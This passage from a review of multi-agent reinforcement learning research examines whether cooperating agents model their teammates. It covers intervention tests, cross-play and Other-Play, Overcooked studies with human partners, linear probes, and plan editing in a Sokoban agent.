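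The recordings showed why. Agent 4 regularly left the apple patch to clean the river, and agent 1 used these two estimates to decide when to eat the apples that grew where agent 4 had been. Overwriting either estimate disrupted agent 1's routine and made it collide with agent 2, and the intervention affected agent 2 only through that collision. An experimenter who looked only at rewards could have mistaken the collision for a failure of teamwork.

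In two-on-two Capture the Flag, Grupen identified a defender and an attacker by the estimates each relied on. The reward fell when Grupen changed the defender's estimates about itself, one opponent or its home flag. The attacker relied on estimates about both flags and all the other agents. Recordings confirmed the two roles.

### The cost of choosing concepts in advance

The method can reveal dependence only on facts the designer listed. If agents coordinate by speed but the list contains only position and orientation, the experimenter has no estimate of speed to overwrite. Grupen acknowledges that people must choose the concepts by hand and suggests that future methods might learn them.

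Putting too much weight on accurate estimates during training also lowers performance. When that weight, $\lambda$, was 0.5 or below, Grupen's agents did as well as ordinary ones. Above 0.75 their rewards fell, and from 5 upwards rewards dropped to zero in every environment except the basic kitchen.

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses a similar design, correcting wrong estimates partly made up for the differences between simulation and real robots.

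The main drawback for research on implicit coordination is that the design requires agents to estimate facts about their teammates, so finding these estimates isn't evidence that a shared reward produces partner models. Only the agents' use of the estimates is informative, and an ordinary network trained on the same task might coordinate differently.

### Why two studies seem to disagree

Barton and colleagues found little influence between trained agents, while Tessera and colleagues' 2026 audit found directed influence in 30 of 37 scenarios. The results are compatible because the studies tested different teams and meant different things by influence.

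The audit didn't include the predator-prey task, and some of its tasks involved messages, which give agents more obvious reasons to respond to each other. It also used IPPO and MAPPO instead of MADDPG. Tessera and colleagues caution that stronger or weaker algorithms may give different results in the same scenario.

The audit's measure, directed action information, can be above zero even when agents ignore each other, as with the light that one agent saw before the other. Suppose each predator sees only the prey. When predator 1 approaches from the left, the prey darts right, and predator 2 turns right to follow it, so predator 1's past actions help predict predator 2's next one. *Relaxation of Some Confusions about Confounders* points out that the related Granger method also indicates false directions of influence when a common cause is hidden.

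The studies also set very different thresholds. Even a weak connection could pass the audit, whereas Barton and colleagues looked for an effect clearly larger than that of independent Chasers.

Together, the studies suggest that trained agents' actions are often statistically related, but they don't show how often an agent would change its actions if its teammate behaved differently. Tessera and colleagues never changed a teammate's actions, and Barton and colleagues made one unusual change in one task.

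### A test for a new system

A better test starts from a saved moment in an ordinary episode. In cooperative navigation, for example, agent B might usually cover landmark 1 while agent A covers landmark 3. The experimenter chooses a moment before either agent has committed to a landmark and saves everything needed to resume the episode, including positions, velocities and any network memory.

From this state, the experimenter runs the episode many times without changing anything. If the policies are stochastic, these runs show how much A's behaviour varies without any intervention. Then the experimenter restores the state and overrides B's next few moves so that B heads for landmark 3. These moves should come from recordings of B in similar situations, so that A doesn't encounter behaviour that is unusual for B. A's policy controls A throughout.

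The effect is the difference in how often A goes to the landmark that B has left:

$$\Delta=P(A\to 1\mid B\text{ redirected})-P(A\to 1\mid B\text{ unaltered})$$

Suppose A goes to landmark 1 in 10 of 100 unaltered runs and in 70 of 100 altered ones. The difference is 60 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If A went there in 14 altered runs instead, the difference would be 4 points with a standard error of 4.6, which is little evidence of adaptation. If everything is deterministic, one run of each kind is enough per state, but the experimenter still needs to test many states.

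A third set of runs, in which B takes a detour but still heads for landmark 1, can show what A responds to. If A changes its target as often as it does when B heads for landmark 3, it is probably reacting to any unusual movement nearby. If A changes its target only when B heads for landmark 3, the response fits the new division of labour, though A might still be using B's position or direction without inferring a goal.

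The experimenter should record A's behaviour before the agents touch, since a collision would change A's path whatever its policy. In a hunt, the prey might also react to the teammate's altered moves, and A might then react to the prey. To rule this out, the experimenter can make the prey repeat its recorded movements for a few steps, both in runs with the altered moves and in runs without them. A's behaviour would then differ between the runs only if A responds to its teammate. Altering only a few moves also keeps A with its usual teammate for most of the episode, which replacing the teammate throughout would not.

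Some existing methods compare futures this way. *MAGIC* (2026) keeps the state and the other agents' current actions the same, changes one agent's action, and measures how its teammates' futures differ. *MAGIC* and *MACIE* both predict the altered futures with a learned model, so an error in the model could look like an effect of the intervention. If the real simulator is available, it's better to rerun the episode in it.

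An experimenter can't always restore the same state. For language-model agents, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that a text history isn't enough if there are hidden states, irreversible operations or changing external services. The experimenter also needs a snapshot of the environment and the random seeds. With physical robots, the closest substitute is to set up similar situations many times and decide at random when to redirect the teammate.

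## Replacement tests: unfamiliar partners

Redirecting a teammate for a few moves leaves the rest of its behaviour familiar, so a harder test is to replace it for the whole episode with a partner the agent has never encountered. Ordinary training doesn't reward agents for preparing for this. If an agent's teammates always leave the same job free, the rule "take that job" earns as much reward as "take whichever job is free" and may be easier to learn. In the Prediction Game, agents relying on a similar habit did badly when programmed newcomers joined the team.

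### Partners with a fixed landmark

Matiisen and colleagues ran a replacement test in cooperative navigation. They trained three agents with MADDPG, then replaced two of them with programmed agents that each went straight to a different fixed landmark, leaving one landmark for the trained agent to cover. They tested every combination of trained agent and free landmark for 4,000 episodes each.

The table shows results for one training run. "Usual team" is the share of the original team's successful episodes in which the agent covered that landmark. "Fixed partners" is how often the agent and its partners covered all three landmarks when only that landmark was free.

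| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, usual team | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Agent 1, fixed partners | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2, usual team | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent 2, fixed partners | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3, usual team | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Agent 3, fixed partners | 5% | 2% | 78% |

Agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the usual team's successful episodes. With fixed partners, it succeeded in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5% when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was. The usual team's successes couldn't reveal this weakness because agents 1 and 2 almost always left landmark 3 free, so agent 3 would have gone there whether it was following a habit or checking what its teammates had left.

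The 99% is also weaker evidence of a habit than it looks, because it counts only the 48% of episodes in which the team covered all the landmarks. If agent 3 had often gone to landmark 1 and met a teammate there, the count would omit those episodes. The results with fixed partners include every episode.

They also show that the other two agents were less rigid. An agent can end an episode at only one landmark, so if its choice didn't depend on its partners, its three success rates could add up to at most 100%. Agent 3's rates add up to 85%, agent 2's to 105% and agent 1's to 110%. Agent 1 therefore seems to adjust its choice a little, although a small excess could also come from episodes in which two landmarks are so close that one agent covers both. The success rate averages 33% over all nine combinations, as it would if each agent always went to its own favourite landmark.

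Matiisen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in every run, and tried three changes to the training:

- **Shuffling.** They randomised the order of the agents in each episode, which changes where each teammate's position appears in an agent's observation. An agent can then no longer assume that the teammate listed first will behave in a particular way. Success rates were about the same with trained and fixed partners.
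- **A shared network.** Although this team was worse at the usual task, its agents coped better with fixed partners than the original ones did.
- **An ensemble.** Each place in the team had several networks, so agents met more varied teammates. They did better with trained partners, but still did much worse with fixed ones. One possible reason is that all the networks for one place learned the same favourite landmark.

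An agent could succeed with every pair of fixed partners without inferring their intentions. These partners go straight to their landmarks and stay there, so the agent could look for the unoccupied landmark.

### Conventions that are equivalent until they meet

Programmed partners are easy to interpret, but a researcher has to invent them. In cross-play, the unfamiliar partners come from separate training runs. Researchers train a team several times from different random starting points, then pair an agent from one run with an agent from another. For a two-player game and runs A and B, the score is

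$$\mathrm{XP}=\tfrac12\left[J(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2)+J(\pi_B^1,\pi_A^2)\right]$$

where $\pi_A^1$ is the policy that run A produced for player 1, and $J$ is the expected return. The self-play score is what agents earn with the partners they trained with. A large gap between the two scores means that performance depends on having trained together.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of two robots about to collide. Each can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. A payoff table from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, fits this situation:

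| | Left | Right | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Right** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Slow down** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Robots that train together learn to swerve to the same side and get a reward of 2. But if half of all training runs settle on left and half on right, two robots from separate runs crash half of the time and get 0 on average. They would do better if both slowed down, which gives a reward of 1, but self-play doesn't favor slowing down because robots that train together get more by swerving.

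### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed the training objective to avoid such clashes. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without any practice together. Their method, Other-Play, requires a list of the task's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave it unchanged, such as swapping left and right. In each training episode, the agent's partner follows the same policy under a randomly chosen relabelling $\phi$:

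$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Suppose a robot slows down with probability $s$ and otherwise swerves. When both robots swerve, the relabelling makes them equally likely to match or crash, so their average reward is 0. In every other case they receive 1. The objective is therefore $1-(1-s)^2$, which is highest when $s=1$, so the robots learn to slow down.

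Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints about colours and ranks. Swapping the names of the colours doesn't change the game, so these swaps are the symmetries the method uses. The highest possible score is 25.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
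| With an extra task, predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The standard agents played almost perfectly with their own partners but very badly with others. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second". Twenty people from a board-game club scored an average of 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with one trained by self-play.

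Other-Play agents cooperate better with unfamiliar partners because training discourages arbitrary choices, and they can do this without working out what a particular partner is doing. Forkel and colleagues obtained even better cross-play in Hanabi with ordinary independent PPO. They increased entropy regularisation, a common training term that encourages random choices, and in some games had the trained agent always take its most likely action. They prove that with enough of this randomness, an idealised form of training leads to the same policy from any starting point. Two agents trained this way cooperate well because they have learned the same policy, even if neither can adapt to a partner. In the card game Yokai, however, agents played very badly when trained with enough randomness to make all runs agree.

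Avoiding arbitrary choices doesn't help when no option stands out. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses the Card Alignment Game, in which two agents must pick the same one of five equivalent cards. Self-play agents always succeeded with the partners they trained with but fell to chance with others. Other-Play agents were at chance with both. When each agent also received a map of where its partner's network was directing its attention, and training tied that attention to the cards, unfamiliar pairs succeeded 82% of the time. Sharing these maps is a form of communication, so the coordination isn't purely implicit, but the result shows that agents sometimes need information from the current episode to agree on a choice.

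Agents from separate runs of the same program are also fairly similar, even though they haven't trained together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this similarity matters by varying technical details of Other-Play training in the game Yokai. Across the 11 versions that played well enough, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the details made little difference, at least in that game. But all the agents had trained with Other-Play. A stricter test, which *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) calls held-out cross-play, uses partners trained by different methods.

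### Overcooked with human partners

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Overcooked kitchens partly to test agents with people. It compared agents trained only with other agents to agents trained with a simple model that imitated recorded human players. Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent. Those paired with agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall.

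The self-play agents had habits that people didn't share. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, a kitchen with a circular path, they expected everyone to walk in a particular direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. The agents trained with the human model used both pots and often adapted to the route a person chose.

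Carroll and colleagues concluded that agents need to account for human behaviour. They mentioned another possible explanation but thought it unlikely. The human model behaved more randomly than a trained agent, so its partners may simply have learned to handle a wider range of situations.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found considerable support for it. They illustrate the problem with a guessing game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an even- or odd-numbered bulb depending on the animal, so Bob can always guess the animal from the bulb's number. But a Bob trained with one Alice learns only about the bulbs she uses. He fails when another Alice presses a different button and lights a bulb he has never seen, even though their conventions don't conflict.

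To test whether the same thing happens in Overcooked, they trained ten agents by self-play and collected situations that arose when these agents played with each other. Each agent then practised starting from those situations, but still only with a copy of itself.

| Kitchen | Standard: self-play | Standard: cross-play | Extra situations: self-play | Extra situations: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
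| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play improved greatly in the last three kitchens, although the agents never trained with other partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners. Their conclusion is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly disappeared. In Coordination Ring, a gap of 71 points remained, so conflicting conventions may still matter there.

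The first two rows also show a weakness of cross-play. In Asymmetric Advantages, agents from separate runs worked together perfectly, even though Carroll and colleagues' agents had trouble with people in that kitchen. Cross-play can't reveal a habit that every run learns, such as using the same pot.

### OvercookedV2

OvercookedV2, by Gessler and colleagues, has cooks who no longer see the whole kitchen and recipes that only one cook may know. In the Demo Cook kitchens, the other cook has to work out the recipe from the ingredients its partner handles, which is close to what people usually mean by reading a teammate's behaviour. In another group of kitchens, the cooks find out only whether a delivered soup was right, so unfamiliar partners have to agree on signals as they play.

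Four training methods all did poorly with unfamiliar partners. In the simpler kitchen where cooks had to agree on signals, self-play agents averaged 145 with their own partners and −81 with others, because wrong deliveries lost points. Practising from extra situations raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −55. The best method, fictitious co-play, reached 6. It trains an agent with a collection of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them.

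In the simpler Demo Cook kitchen, however, extra situations raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. Benintendi and colleagues later raised the score of Gessler and colleagues' Other-Play agents with unfamiliar partners from 47 to 117 by centring the image each agent received on the agent itself. With the original images, the agents had developed habits tied to fixed places in the kitchen. Sharing attention maps raised the score further, to 132. Much of the original failure in this kitchen therefore had little to do with failing to interpret a partner's actions.

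### Training with varied partners

Fictitious co-play usually produces one policy for all partners. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that such a policy may learn behaviour that works only tolerably with everyone. They instead group ten training partners by how well the partners cooperate with each other. For each group, they train a specialist policy and a network that predicts what partners in that group intend to do next, such as picking up an onion. During play, the agent compares these predictions with those of a general network trained on all the groups, and uses the specialist for the group whose predictions match most closely.

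With ten new partners, this agent did better on average than a single policy trained with the whole collection. It matched or beat that policy in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. This is good evidence that recognising a partner's type can help, but the researchers built this ability into the agent, as with Grupen's concept estimates. The agent may not need to represent intentions, since performance was only slightly worse when Ni and colleagues replaced their 44 intentions with the six basic actions, such as moving left.

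In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. Their agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner will do. They first tested it in a simpler task, where two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained in a single environment failed when the goals moved. Self-play agents trained in many environments could handle new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, these self-play agents scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and environments.

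In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent. The new agent scored highest, although it had never trained in the test kitchens and most of the others had. People also rated it as more adaptable. Its training partners were no more varied in these kitchens than those used for fictitious co-play, according to a measure based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, so partner variety alone is unlikely to explain its advantage. Cross-play scores fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task.

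In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent adapted to its partner's skill. It tended to put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but if the partner was less skilled, it tended to use the other pot, which needed only one more onion. The visible situation was the same, so the difference must have come from the agent's memory. The agent may have been tracking its partner's ability, or just how slowly the work had gone so far. Neither requires knowing the partner's goal.

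### Partner changes that would separate the explanations

An agent that fails with a stranger has specialised, at least partly, in its known partners. It may still understand something about cooperation, since people rely on conventions too. A driver used to keeping left may swerve the wrong way in a country where people keep right. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that methods designed to avoid conventions fail with partners who rely on them. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Overcooked with trained agents. When the agents' known conventions called for different actions, the most common convention best matched people's play only half of the time, so an agent that knew only that convention would often have been wrong.

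People can also recover during a game, as Carroll and colleagues saw when players worked out an agent's fixed route and kept out of its way. Researchers should therefore record whether coordination improves over repeated encounters with the same stranger, as well as the average score. An agent that changes sides after two collisions, instead of continuing to collide in the same place out of habit, has adapted, though it may have learned only which way its partner walks.

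Success with unfamiliar partners is just as ambiguous, because wide experience can prepare an agent for many partners without it inferring their goals. Varying the partner's manner and goal independently can help separate these possibilities. A partner that makes the usual soup but pauses or takes another route tests whether the agent can handle new situations. A partner that moves in familiar ways but has a different goal is a stronger test of whether the agent infers goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of an agent that trained with partners making onion soup and then spoils a person's tomato soup.

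An agent that had met tomato-soup makers in training might help this person just by recognising the type. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) describes a useful comparison in Hanabi between partners whose policies belong to the set the agent knows and partners whose policies don't. In a kitchen version, an agent could learn to make onion, tomato and mushroom soup alone, but train only with partners that make onion or tomato soup. It would then meet a partner that is trying to make mushroom soup. Any failure to help couldn't come from not knowing the recipe. An agent that only recognises familiar types would treat the new partner as an onion-soup or tomato-soup maker.

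The agent might still copy what it sees, for example by adding a mushroom to a pot that already contains one. The test therefore has to measure what the agent does before the first mushroom goes in, when the partner has only walked past the onions and tomatoes. Some partners should also walk past the onions and then turn back for one. An agent that has learned to fetch mushrooms whenever its partner passes the onions will then bring the wrong ingredient.

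## Internal evidence: what agents' networks encode about their teammates

An agent that helps an unfamiliar partner before the partner's goal is obvious may have inferred the goal, or it may have learned to respond to a cue that happens to match it. Researchers often can't tell which from behaviour alone, so some examine the agent's network. In a simulation, they can record the activity of every unit at every step and check whether it contains information about a teammate.

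### Linear probes

A network's hidden layers lie between its input and its output, and the activity of a hidden layer at one step is a list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a given fact, such as a teammate's destination, from that list. For each possible answer $k$, it computes a score

$$\ell_k=w_k\cdot g+b_k$$

where $g$ is the hidden activity, $w_k$ is a list of weights and $b_k$ is a constant. The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on recorded episodes in which they know the right answer, then test the probe on other episodes. The agent's own network stays as it was.

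The probe has to be simple. A more powerful classifier could work out a teammate's destination by itself from almost any record of positions, so its success would reveal little about the agent. A linear probe can only add up what it receives. For example, suppose a teammate stands at 0 on a line and always goes to the nearer of two landmarks:

| Position of landmark 1 | Position of landmark 2 | Teammate goes to |
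|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | Landmark 1 |
| −1 | 3 | Landmark 1 |
| 3 | −1 | Landmark 2 |
| −3 | 1 | Landmark 2 |

No linear probe can get all four cases right from the landmarks' positions. The probe's score for landmark 1 minus its score for landmark 2 is a weighted sum of the positions plus a constant. When the differences for the first two rows are added, the positions cancel out and leave twice the constant. The last two rows give the same sum, but getting all four cases right would require one sum to be positive and the other negative. If a hidden layer contains the two distances, the probe only has to subtract one from the other.

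A fact can be easier to read from a reactive policy's hidden activity than from its observations, even though all its information comes from those observations. In this example, the network has only computed distances, not inferred a goal.

A probe's accuracy means little without controls. Researchers can compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, or of a probe given raw observations or random numbers. Probing an untrained copy of the network is also useful, because even a layer with random weights can combine its inputs in ways that make some facts easier to decode.

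### Reading destinations in cooperative navigation

Matiisen and colleagues used linear probes to test whether agents in cooperative navigation represent each other's intentions. They recorded 4,000 episodes and trained a separate probe for each of the 25 time steps to predict which landmark each agent would cover at the end. They held out a quarter of the episodes for testing.

The probes predicted a teammate's final landmark from an agent's first hidden layer with 50–70% accuracy, where chance is 33%. They did worse with the raw observations or the second hidden layer, and no better than chance with the agent's actions. Accuracy was above chance at the first step and rose as the episode went on. Matiisen and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to model each other's intentions.

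These figures come from teams trained with a shuffled order of agents, because agents in the ordinary teams had favourite landmarks that made the test uninformative. In the successful episodes of the ordinary team described earlier, always guessing an agent's favourite would be right about 83% of the time, without looking at the network. If agents have no favourites, a constant guess is right only about a third of the time, so higher accuracy must come from something that varies between episodes. The result therefore describes the shuffled teams, and it is unclear how much the more rigid agents in ordinary teams encoded.

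Starting positions could explain the early accuracy, because they partly predict where each agent will end, and these reactive agents had little other information to act on. Later, a teammate's position becomes a better predictor because the teammate is closer to its destination. The comparison with raw observations doesn't rule this out, since a linear probe can't properly compare distances using positions. A better baseline would predict that the teammate will end at the landmark nearest to it. If that baseline were as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that the hidden layer contained anything more about intentions.

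The probes may also have used an agent's own plan to predict its teammates' destinations. Suppose agent A's hidden layer reveals only A's destination. In a team that always covers all three landmarks, a probe could rule out A's landmark and guess between the other two, predicting B's destination with 50% accuracy without any information about B. The effect would be smaller in a team that often fails to cover all three, but the probes generally predicted an agent's own destination more accurately than its teammates'. Some of the accuracy above the 33% expected by chance may therefore come from information about A.

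The landmarks are in different places in each episode, so accelerating to the left could fit any combination of destinations. The failure to read destinations from actions is therefore not evidence against intention-reading either. Matiisen and colleagues acknowledge that their result may seem far from reading intentions, but regard it as a necessary building block. They established that the network makes information related to teammates' destinations easier to read.

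### Partners with different abilities

A teammate's position is a good clue to its destination, so agents in cooperative navigation have little need for a partner model. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) designed a version of Overcooked in which the partner may be fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving soup, or the reverse. A single observation shows the learning agent where its partner is, but the agent has to watch for a while to find out how fast the partner does each task.

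The agent had a recurrent network with 128 memory units. It earned rewards for delivered soups and, early in training, for progress such as putting onions in a pot. The training objective did not reward it for predicting or describing its partner. The partner combined two pretrained networks, one for each subtask. The partner's speed at each subtask depended on how many steps it had to wait between actions. The researchers drew these waiting times from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 during training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in the tests.

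The agent also had a special action that set the partner's subtask. For instance, if the partner was quick with ingredients but slow at serving, the agent could assign the partner to ingredients and serve the soup itself.

Across five kitchens, this agent scored higher with unseen partners than an agent without memory or one that had trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the subtask they were faster at. However, the unseen partners differed from the training partners only in speed. They used the same subtask networks, so the test didn't include new habits or conventions.

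Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained probes to predict the partner's speed at each subtask from the agent's hidden activity, averaged from the start of the episode up to a given step. They compared the full set-up with an agent that had trained with only one partner and an agent that had met many partners but couldn't set their subtask. At the start of the episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose in all three conditions, and was highest in the full set-up. It was much lower for the agent that couldn't influence its partners, which encoded less about their speeds than the agent trained with only one partner did.

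The researchers conclude that partner models emerge when agents can control the division of tasks. The difference between conditions fits this conclusion but could have other causes. When the agent had no influence, its partner switched subtasks halfway through, so until then the agent had seen it do only one of the two. An agent with control can try its partner on both. Its hidden activity may also reflect which subtask it has been assigning, and a probe could use that choice to predict the partner's speeds. A stricter comparison would feed recordings of the same episodes to all the networks and then probe them.

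The agent trained with one partner never needed to tell fast partners from slow ones, but its hidden activity still contained some information about their speeds. A memory of recent events will often preserve such information whether or not the agent has any use for it.

The result also depended on the agent's own speed. The researchers gave it a waiting time of 2 steps for both subtasks, because a faster agent learned to work the same way whatever its partner's abilities, while a slower one struggled to learn an effective policy. They also selected the best of five training runs for each kitchen. The experiment therefore shows that partner models can arise under favourable conditions, but not how common they are.

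### Changing the partner halfway

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner during the episode. In training, each episode had a 50% chance of a replacement, at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through its 600 steps. In the test, the first partner was fast at ingredients and slow at serving, and at step 300 a partner with the opposite abilities took over.

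In all three kitchens tested, soup production recovered after the partner changed. The agent mostly assigned the first partner to ingredients and the second to serving. On a two-dimensional map of the agent's hidden activity, the average positions before and after the change roughly matched those from episodes spent entirely with the first and second kinds of partner, respectively.

This adaptation happens within an episode, while the agent's weights are fixed. The agent might be estimating how fast its partner does each job, but it could also be following a simpler rule, such as changing the partner's subtask when there has been little progress for a while. That rule requires some memory of recent progress, but no record of how good the partner is at either job.

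Even if the agent estimates its partner's abilities, the experiment differs from implicit coordination in two ways. First, the special action lets the agent control its partner, which always does the subtask the agent selects. Ordinary teammates in a shared-reward task can't control each other this way. Second, the probes test whether the network encodes the partner's abilities, rather than its intentions. The agent has little reason to infer which subtask its partner is pursuing, because it chose the subtask itself.

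### Agents that cannot see their partner

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained blind agents, which observed only their own location, their orientation and what they were holding. This experiment used a different set-up, in which the partners only prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. The test partners did so 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time, so they were all either competent or nearly useless.

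| Blind agent | Soups per episode |
|---|---|
| Memory, varied training partners | 9.43 |
| Memory, one training partner | 5.8 |
| No memory | 1.08 |

The researchers interpret this as the agent modelling a partner it cannot see. An agent can learn about an unseen partner from the partner's effects on the kitchen. If the agent brings a dish to the pot and comes away with soup, someone has probably been adding onions. But these scores measure deliveries, not what the networks encode. A blind agent without memory would also struggle to track its own work, such as how many onions it has put in the pot, so its very low score need not come from lacking a partner model.

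The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is better evidence that experience with varied partners helps, but the gap could also come from wider experience of the kitchen. In Gessler and colleagues' Overcooked tests, such experience improved coordination even without new training partners.

### Skill without a control channel

Related evidence comes from agents that could not tell their partners what to do. Zhang and colleagues trained Overcooked agents with varied partners in varied kitchens, then tested whether a linear classifier could use an agent's hidden activity to identify its partner's stage of training (early, middle or late). In the agent they examined, accuracy was consistently above chance and improved during the episode. An agent trained by self-play in varied kitchens showed no such improvement over chance.

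In games with people, the participants whom the classifiers labelled as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, although the relationship was loose.

The agents' actions depended on the partner's skill too. Zhang and colleagues collected 8,000 episodes with partners from each stage and picked out game states that an agent had reached more than ten times with each kind of partner. Within each state, they measured the mutual information between the agent's action and the partner's stage. In all five kitchens, the mutual information was higher than when they shuffled the stage labels between episodes.

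The hidden activity and the actions both vary with the partner's skill, but this is a correlation, and the pace of the work could account for both. The agent was also trained to predict the next state of the game, so its hidden activity does not come from the shared reward alone. Zhang and colleagues describe the hidden activity as capturing broad skill, not specific intentions.

### Presence, use and goals

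Probing results can be easy to overinterpret. If a probe can predict from agent A's hidden activity that agent B will end at landmark 1, that information may still not affect A's policy, and even if it does, it may not represent B's goal.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads B's destination better than suitable baselines do |
| A's policy uses it | Changing this part of the activity, and nothing else, changes what A does |
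| It represents B's goal as such | The same pattern appears whenever B has this goal, whatever its position or route, and changing the pattern affects A as a change of goal would |

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example of information that is present in a network but not necessarily used, from language models trained by reinforcement learning to play a board game. Facts about the board could be read perfectly from the models even before this training. But when the researchers pushed the activity in the middle layers from the pattern for "X to move" towards the pattern for "O to move", the change did not by itself determine the model's move. Information about the board became decisive only in later layers.

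Grupen's kitchen experiments avoided part of this problem because the networks had to base their actions on named estimates, which a researcher could overwrite. An ordinary network has no named estimates, so a researcher has to find where the information is before changing it.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a single agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do, but the researchers suspected that it formed plans internally.

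The agent's network has 32 numbers in each layer for every square of the board. The researchers trained probes to predict from these numbers whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The correct answers came from the agent's later moves.

The answer for most squares is "never", so accuracy would be misleading. If 90% of squares are "never", a probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which scores each of the five answers on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the five scores. The always-"never" probe would score only about 0.19 out of 1. Probes given the agent's hidden activity scored far higher than probes given the raw board.

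To find out whether the agent used this information, the researchers added a probe's weights to the activity for a chosen square:

$$g'=g+w_k$$

This pushes the activity towards answer $k$. They built puzzles that could be solved by a short or a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

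| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits using the probe weights redirected the agent much more often than edits using random weights, so the agent does use the information the probes decode. The control is essential because random weights also redirected the agent in about 30% of cases for most kinds of edit. Bush and colleagues also found examples in which the decoded plan changed to the long route, as expected if the edit had altered the plan and not just the next move.

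*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a method that adjusts the network's activity so that a probe gives a chosen answer, and reports that this precision was needed to influence the agent's actions on difficult levels.

An edit can push a network towards an output without recreating the state that normally leads to it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, examined two cases in which adding a fixed pattern to a language model's activity changed its answers. The added patterns were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural difference in activity, and patterns of natural size had little effect.

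### Disrupting information about a partner

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use internal information about a partner. They trained pairs of recurrent agents on a task modelled on a mouse experiment. Each agent moves on its own side of a barrier and has to reach a port within two time steps of its partner. Arriving alone incurs a penalty. The agents have separate networks and can see each other's positions.

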